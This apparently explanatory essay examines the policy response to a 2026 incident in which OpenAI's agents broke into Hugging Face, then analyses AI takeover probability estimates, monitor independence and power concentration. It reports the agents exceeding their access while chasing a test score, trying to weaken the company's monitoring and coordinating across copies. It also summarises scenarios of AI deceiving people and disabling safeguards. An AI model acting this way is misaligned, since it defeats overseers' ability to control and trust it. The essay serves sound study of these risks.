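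The AI Kill Switch Act is the measure closest in date to OpenAI's disclosure of the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after the disclosure. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. However, it covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. This may be because its sponsors had already planned most of the bill.

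OpenAI's pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra are the clearest effects of these incidents. A company in a close race has no obvious commercial reason to stop training its best models, and OpenAI stopped just as it was disclosing new incidents. But OpenAI set the conditions for these measures itself, so they are also the ones it could most easily end. In October the American government published ten recommended practices for handling such incidents, which are also voluntary.

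### Why Congress was slow

By mid-September Congress had a problem to address, several proposals and some willing sponsors, but almost no time to pass a bill. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) attributes a new urgency that week to the warnings from industry leaders. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the election. In Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), Senator John Kennedy said passing an AI bill before then "would be impossible". Republican senators blocked attempts to rush two safety bills through.

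House leaders also disagreed about whether to act. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves, and warned against losing the lead to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate legislation. If the same warnings had come in February, supporters of legislation would have had more time to negotiate but would still have faced this disagreement.

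Attention did last until the election. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines fear of rogue AI with anger about data centres. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so we can't attribute the result to the breach.

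Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Another shock that autumn led to binding rules much faster. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had identified a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The following week it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its export blacklist.

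The department may have been working on the rule already. Conditions were also better for quick action, because the department needed no new law, legislators had several chip bills ready, and both Johnson and Jeffries wanted further restrictions. This shock could affect which country leads in AI but do little to stop an American company from losing control of its systems.

Congress may still change federal law in response to the July breach. If it took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law in December 2027. By then other companies may have had worse accidents, or the public may have lost interest.

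### Reactor orders and Three Mile Island

People often say the accident at Three Mile Island ended the growth of American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the plant in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

But reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates and construction costs had risen.

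Without the accident, orders might have recovered a little in the 1980s. But even at the average rate of 1975 to 1978, utilities would have ordered only about 33 reactors in ten years, fewer than in 1973 alone. After the accident, utilities kept finishing plants they had already started, so the number in operation grew from about 70 in 1979 to more than 100 by 1990. France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, kept building reactors.

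The accident had a clearer effect on how companies ran their plants. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of 1979. Membership was voluntary at first, but insurers later required it, and a federal regulator could close a plant that ignored serious problems. The White House accord on AI has no such backing from insurers or a regulator.

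A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the firm that built both reactors had urged the firm to give operators clearer instructions. The warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time. As at OpenAI, some people had already seen the problem, but only a public accident made the whole industry deal with it.

President Carter appointed a 12-person commission of inquiry within weeks, and it could compel witnesses to testify. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), the former presidential adviser Zoë Baird asks Congress to create a commission, citing the ones that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

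The comparison gives some reason to expect AI accidents to change safety practices more than the amount of AI that companies build. Nuclear power was already losing customers when the accident happened, whereas AI companies in 2026 were gaining customers and spending more and more on chips. One case can't establish a general rule, and a much deadlier AI accident might cause governments to stop development, however large the economic losses.

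### Whether AI progress slowed

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late autumn. Anthropic and Google were competing for first place with new models. The companies were still improving their products soon after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

Their models might still have improved more slowly than they would have otherwise. Epoch AI's index of capabilities had been rising by about 13 points a year, so a two-month halt in all progress would have left it about two points lower. The uncertainty range for a single model's score spans more than nine points. Only a complete halt of about eight months would make a difference that large, so a short pause would not yet be detectable in the index.

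People who think competition decides the outcome can point to the new releases and to the rules that were already coming. They can argue that the incidents only brought forward a reaction that growing capability would have produced anyway. The case that events can redirect development is that a leading company stopped training its best models and withheld a finished one, which nobody would have predicted from competition alone.

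So far, the evidence from 2026 on the pace of AI development fits the first reading better. The question is still open for the rules that will govern AI, because the most important decisions fall to a Congress that first meets in January 2027.

Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since companies disclosed several more incidents that autumn. But OpenAI's agents had tried to weaken the company's monitoring, and if later systems succeed, the public might not hear of the next breach.

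### Who gains power from the response

A government's response to an AI accident can make power more or less concentrated. A law that lets officials shut down dangerous AI could stop a company or an AI system from seizing control, but it could also help a president seize it.

| Response | How it could spread power | How it could concentrate power |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | More people learn what companies' systems can do | Large companies can afford the costs more easily than small ones |
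| Federal power to stop a model | It puts a limit on AI companies | The president's officials decide which companies may operate |
| Federal rules that override state laws | They offer little here | One government replaces many independent ones |
| A joint slowdown by leading companies | Their rivals have time to catch up | A few executives decide how fast the technology advances |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A president who controlled the department could threaten companies that opposed him and leave loyal ones alone. The bill requires the department to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but the president also appoints their leaders.

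Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could soon cause a disaster, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion or include death or serious injury for more than 50 people. These conditions would make it harder to abuse the power to block models for political ends, but might also stop the government from acting in time. In *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), one critic says the bill could make it harder to block dangerous models than it is now. Anthropic has said it will reconsider the thresholds.

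Some federal proposals would also remove a check on presidential power. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state AI laws. If states keep their powers, a president who captured the federal regulator would still face state attorneys general and courts that he did not control. The reworked FRONTIER Act would preserve more of this check because it would override only weaker state laws.

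The industry's voluntary slowdown raises a similar problem. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating the slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out. Both objections could apply even if the danger is real, because an agreement that prevents a disaster may also protect its members from competition.

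The accord relies on a committee of each company's board to make executives fix what auditors find. This check is weak where the board can't prevail over the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1% of its shareholder votes after it goes public, although an independent trust can elect most of its board.

Mandatory incident reports may be the safest response, because they inform many people without giving anyone the power to choose which AI systems run. They would also make the exposure of incidents depend less on whether an employee happens to speak out. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to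 report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. If only that department saw the reports, though, the public would still depend on officials to tell it what had happened.

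## What chance implies for the probability of an AI takeover

Two people who think accidents can redirect AI development, and who agree about how much of history depends on chance, may still disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. One may think it likely because so many things could go wrong that one of them eventually will, while the other may think it unlikely because it would take a long run of bad luck.

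People disagree about how accidents would combine to cause an AI takeover. Suppose ten independent accidents each have an even chance of happening. If any one of them is enough to cause a takeover, the probability of a takeover is about 99.9%. If all ten are needed, it is about 0.1%. The accidents are equally random in both cases, so we can't estimate the probability from the claim that chance matters a great deal unless we also know how many accidents a takeover would require.

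### Five dangers at once

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) describes a disaster with many possible triggers, which he considers the typical way a catastrophe would happen. He thinks AI development could also go very well. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

In his scenario, AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and a year later the companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. The companies can make AI behave well enough to be extremely useful, but they don't know how to make superintelligence behave well. Their systems regularly try to deceive people or switch off safeguards, but everyone keeps using them because none of these failures seems bad enough to outweigh the benefits. At least three companies are within six months of one another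 when the step from AI that transforms the economy to superintelligence begins, and that step takes between six months and three years.

Nobody can stop the race. Executives know they are racing, but they need investors' money for the next model. The armed forces and intelligence agencies partly control the companies, but it is unclear who is responsible for what. The United States and China each fear that the other will use AI to seize power. Most citizens dislike AI but have little influence over it. Everyone's decisions are understandable given the pressure they are under, and everyone blames somebody else. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War.

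Five dangers then become serious at about the same time:

- Countries go to war because one of them has gained an advantage in AI, or because others expect it to.
- A country or a malicious group uses AI to cause enormous harm, for example by creating a new pandemic.
- A company becomes too powerful for any government to control, and seizes power.
- A country that controls superintelligence seizes power over the others.
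- AI that nobody controls takes over.

Hobbhahn says it is very hard to predict which of these would happen first. Only the last is an AI takeover. The third is an AI-enabled power grab, and so is the fourth if a small group directs the country. A war or a pandemic might leave power no more concentrated than before. So even if some disaster were almost certain, chance could decide whether it was an AI takeover, a human dictatorship or a pandemic.

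Hobbhahn gives no probabilities for the five dangers. If each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would depend on how correlated they were.

| How the five dangers are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of them can strike | 50% | 10% |
| They are independent | 41% | 10% |
| There is an even chance of a tense race, which gives each a 20% chance, and without it none can strike | 34% | 10% |
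| They always strike together | 10% | 10% |

Having many possible triggers raises the chance that some disaster happens, but it does not raise the chance of an AI takeover and could even lower it slightly. If the first danger to occur prevented the rest, and the dangers were otherwise independent, an AI takeover would account for about a fifth of the 41% chance of disaster, or 8%.

The third row is closest to Hobbhahn's story, since he traces all five dangers to the same race and unprepared institutions. Some of his assumptions already look doubtful. For example, he expected that AI would not be a core topic for most voters at first, but it was already a major issue in the American elections of 2026. If pressure from voters slowed the race, all five dangers would shrink together.

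### Six steps to a takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke one kind of disaster into steps that must all happen. He estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070 if all the earlier ones did.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
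| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leaves almost all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

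Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. The first five give 5.4%, his estimate for the takeover itself, and the sixth adds the judgement that the takeover would be a disaster.

Carlsmith's first four steps have a combined probability of 13.5%, so he thought a trillion-dollar failure was more than twice as likely as a takeover. He thought people would probably contain a failure of that size, which would cost about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Frightening incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or worldwide bans, and he points out that people have limited nuclear power and avoided human cloning. But he also lists ways this correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from experience, careless developers might outcompete careful ones, or a system might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk.

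In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never been confident in the exact figure. His low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied with his mood.

A long list of steps can also lower the estimate artificially. Someone who is unsure about every step and gives each one a 50% chance will get 12.5% from three steps but only 1.6% from six. Carlsmith knew about this problem and repeated the exercise with three steps, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, though he admits this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

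A takeover could also happen without all six steps. Somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, for example, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, but he would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Many things that must go right

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a very different estimate, putting the chance that AGI leads to ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He thinks ruin has many possible causes and that avoiding it requires several things to go right. People need a strategy for deploying AGI without global destruction, they need to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds AGI has to work well enough internally to deploy it safely.

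EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's conjunctive model, in which catastrophe requires all of his conditions, with Soares's disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

A disjunctive argument about ruin implies that survival requires several things to all go right, so it has the same weakness as a long list of steps. If each of Soares's three requirements had an independent 46% chance of going right, all three would go right about 10% of the time, leaving a 90% chance of ruin. Someone could therefore reach roughly his conclusion by being a little pessimistic about each requirement. To get 90% from Carlsmith's six steps, they would have to give the steps an average probability of more than 98%.

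Neither writer can settle the matter with a longer list. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the research institute where Soares works, adds another set of alternatives. AI that can do science and engineering might quickly outperform humans because it is faster, or because it is better at mathematics, and each such advantage might be enough without the others. These alternatives make it more likely that AI would be *able* to take control, which is one step a takeover requires. But they have no bearing on whether the AI would try, and a takeover can't be more likely than the least likely step it requires.

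### Whether blocking one route blocks the others

We can test which model fits better by asking what would happen if people solved one of the problems. Suppose researchers found a cheap and reliable way to build AI that never seeks power against its users' wishes. On Carlsmith's model, this would remove the third step and nearly all of the risk he describes. He writes that he would be a lot less worried if he learned that any one of his steps was false. On Soares's model, one requirement would be met, but a badly run company might still not use the method.

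Both responses could be right at different times. Even careless companies will adopt the safe method if it is also the cheapest way to build useful AI, but if it makes AI slower or more expensive, each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this test to a range of disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step makes that route less likely, but that we also have to look for other routes and for weaknesses that several routes share. They don't estimate a probability. They think each link needs its own evidence, and that evidence of serious harm from AI is not evidence of a complete path to extinction.

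If the five dangers were independent, eliminating rogue AI would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from 41% to 34%. If they always occurred together, eliminating rogue AI would leave that chance at 10%, because the other four could still occur together. In that case, removing their shared cause would prevent all five.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. AI would destroy humanity only if all four failed.

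If each of the four ways to avoid destruction had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. If a shared cause made all four work or all four fail, with equal probability, the chance would be 50%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the four face structurally independent challenges. This seems doubtful, because a race to develop AI that prevented a ban would also leave companies less time to align and monitor their systems.

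They also argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Getting the chance of destruction below 1% requires an average of about 68% confidence in each safeguard. That confidence is harder to justify than it sounds, because each estimate has to assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. The estimate for oversight, for example, has to assume that powerful AI exists, nobody has banned it and its goals are dangerous.

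Independence matters just as much when one AI system monitors another. If each monitor misses 30% of violations independently of the others, three monitors together miss less than 3%. If the monitors cooperate with the system they are watching, adding more of them doesn't help. Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks today's models seldom cooperate in this way. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he says that when models misbehave, they usually misunderstand the task or pursue it by the wrong means, rather than secretly working towards an unrelated aim that they all share.

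The breach of Hugging Face suggests, however, that copies of a model can coordinate when they are given the same task, even if they share no secret aim.

### How much chance a confident forecast leaves room for

An AI takeover can't be almost certain and also depend mostly on a coming event that could go either way, such as an election, though people sometimes claim both. Suppose the event has even odds, and the probability of a takeover is *a* if it happens and *b* if it doesn't. The overall probability is then (*a* + *b*) / 2. Neither *a* nor *b* can be more than 1, so if the overall probability is 0.95, both must be at least 0.9.

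| Overall probability of a takeover | Most that an even-odds event can separate | Most of the variance it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and 1 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 and 1 | 5% |

Someone who is 95% sure of a takeover can't also think that a close election will decide whether there is one. The same applies to someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely. If the overall probability is 0.05, an event with even odds, such as a close election, can at most make the probability 0 under one outcome and 0.1 under the other.

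Less likely events can make a larger difference. If a takeover has a 95% chance of happening, an accident with a 5% chance could be the only thing that would prevent it. Survival could also depend on several events, and if it required four coin tosses to all come up heads, the chance of a takeover would be about 94%. Anyone who survived would owe their survival entirely to luck. Soares can therefore consistently think both that survival depends heavily on chance and that ruin is very likely.

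A takeover probability near one half leaves the most room for chance, but it doesn't mean that chance matters, because the uncertainty may be about facts about AI that no accident will change. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists several such facts, including how closely AI trained on human examples will share human values.

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single part, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose out of a drawing of a face. A child drawing from memory may do that, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. She thinks AI that learns values in the same way might come close enough to human values, unless it is only pretending to have them until it is free to act on others.

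Advanced AI may be fairly safe if Grace is right about this and dangerous if she is wrong, whichever company builds it. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely could put the chance of a takeover at 50% and still think that luck, such as an election result, a leak or a resignation, would not affect whether one happens. Research could still change their estimate a great deal.

### Close calls and hindsight

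Judging how much depends on chance requires judging what nearly happened, and experts do this inconsistently. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how specialists in world politics respond to close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history almost took a different course. They tended to reject a close call if it threatened their preferred explanation of the past. But when their forecasts had failed, they readily said that the predicted event had nearly happened or still might. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

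People who argue about AI could easily do the same. Someone who thinks competition decides everything may dismiss a near disaster by saying it could never have gone further, and someone who predicted a takeover by 2030 may say in 2031 that it almost happened.

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. If the next ten years pass without a takeover, many people will probably feel that there was never much danger, even if the world was only lucky.

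The obvious remedy is to imagine in detail how events could have gone differently, but this can cause the opposite mistake of overestimating how likely those alternatives were. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts about the Cuban Missile Crisis. When the experts considered the ways it could have ended in greater violence one by one, they judged such endings more likely. Some gave probabilities for peace and war that added up to more than 100%. Vivid scenarios like *AI 2027* or Hobbhahn's may have the same effect on readers.

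Surviving a near miss is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the world gets through five incidents in which AI could have permanently escaped human control. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a takeover, the chance of getting through all five would be 95%. If each had a 10% chance, it would still be 59%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 62%. Even surviving ten incidents would not rule out a risk of about 26% per incident at the usual 95% confidence level.

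The reason nothing worse happened is more informative than the fact that nothing did. In 1983, several people still had to act after Petrov before the Soviet Union could launch its missiles, a safeguard that would have helped in other false alarms too. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing a test score, and nobody can rely on the next group's goal being equally harmless.

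People often draw the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. In an experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), volunteers decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier missions had narrowly avoided damage were more willing to take the risk than those who didn't know this.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that if we rely on the historical record, we will underestimate how often disasters that leave no survivors happen, because nobody could have lived to record one in our own past. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). If he is right, a long record without such disasters is evidence that they are rare, but the record for AI is still very short and includes only a handful of incidents.

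### What the published probabilities measure

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from a few per cent to more than 90%, partly because they cover different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of taking over, but called this a wild guess. That September, Dario Amodei said at an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's description could cover a human dictatorship or a pandemic as well as an AI takeover.

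In a 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues asked different groups of AI researchers slightly different questions. The median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for this happening because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Hundreds of researchers answered each version, so the difference probably comes from the wording, perhaps because a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

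| Estimate | What it covers | Probability | Does it include power grabs by humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | An existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power | More than 10% | No |
| Soares, 2022 | AGI leads to ruin within our lifetimes | More than 90% | No, he leaves out misuse |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | Median of 5% | Possibly |
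| Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | 10 to 20% | No |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Possibly |

Cappelen and colleagues define human survival so broadly that an estimate of it could be high even if an AI takeover were very likely. They count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. That could be a takeover in the usual sense, because humans could not take control back.

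Writers on AI-enabled power grabs have mostly described how they could happen and how to prevent them, without giving percentages. 80,000 Hours calls some of the mechanisms behind extreme power concentration "decently likely", which is hard to compare with Hinton's figure. Barak thinks AI is more likely than not to turn out well, but that leaves up to a 50% chance for all bad outcomes combined. It is therefore hard to say from the published figures whether AI systems or the people who control them are more likely to seize power.

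Adding the chance of an AI takeover to the chance of a power grab by people could overstate the total chance that either happens, because the same conditions could lead to both. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

### When preventing one disaster makes another more likely

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, no single event will be to blame. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and, like Hobbhahn, compares it to the First World War, which had one trigger but many underlying causes.

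In one of his examples, people blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public. The best AI is now available only to the companies and to national security agencies. China stops sharing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

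The decision to restrict new models in this story responds to a real danger, because fewer terrorists can misuse a model that the public can't reach. But the restriction also hides AI progress from outsiders, widens the gap between those with access and everyone else, and makes rival governments more afraid of one another.

Barak sees this as a conflict between control and distribution. Controls such as limits on who can use advanced models reduce the danger from terrorists and perhaps from rogue AI, but they can also leave powerful systems with a small group that nobody else can check. Distributing AI widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it gives more people the means to do harm. Which approach is better may depend on the threat. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, so he favours distributing it widely for that purpose. He is less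 sure about biological weapons, and sees restrictions on dangerous advice as a way to gain time while governments build other defences.

A measure can make an AI takeover less likely and still leave us no safer overall if it makes a human power grab more likely. If the two events were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 19%. A restriction that cut the first to 5% but raised the second to 15% would leave that chance at about 19%.

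A pause in development has the same problem. It could give safety researchers time to catch up, but Barak thinks it might also entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Inspectors with enough access to enforce a pause would also hold considerable power. He still thinks a pause that outsiders could verify should remain an option.

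He also disagrees with people who want to prevent power grabs by training AI to refuse to help. A system in a secret military facility may know too little about the outside world to recognise that it is helping with a power grab. If developers let it investigate its superiors and leak their secrets, they would be trusting it to decide when to defy humans, which is much the same freedom that an AI takeover would require. This objection is weaker against a model that refuses a clearly illegal order and does nothing more, because refusing requires far less freedom.

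Barak would rather give strong AI to the courts, legislators and journalists who watch over governments. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human official. Its operators could also let it see secrets they would not show a person, because they could erase its memory afterwards. This could help prevent a seizure of power by AI systems or by the people who control them, as long as the people who control the monitors are not planning one themselves.
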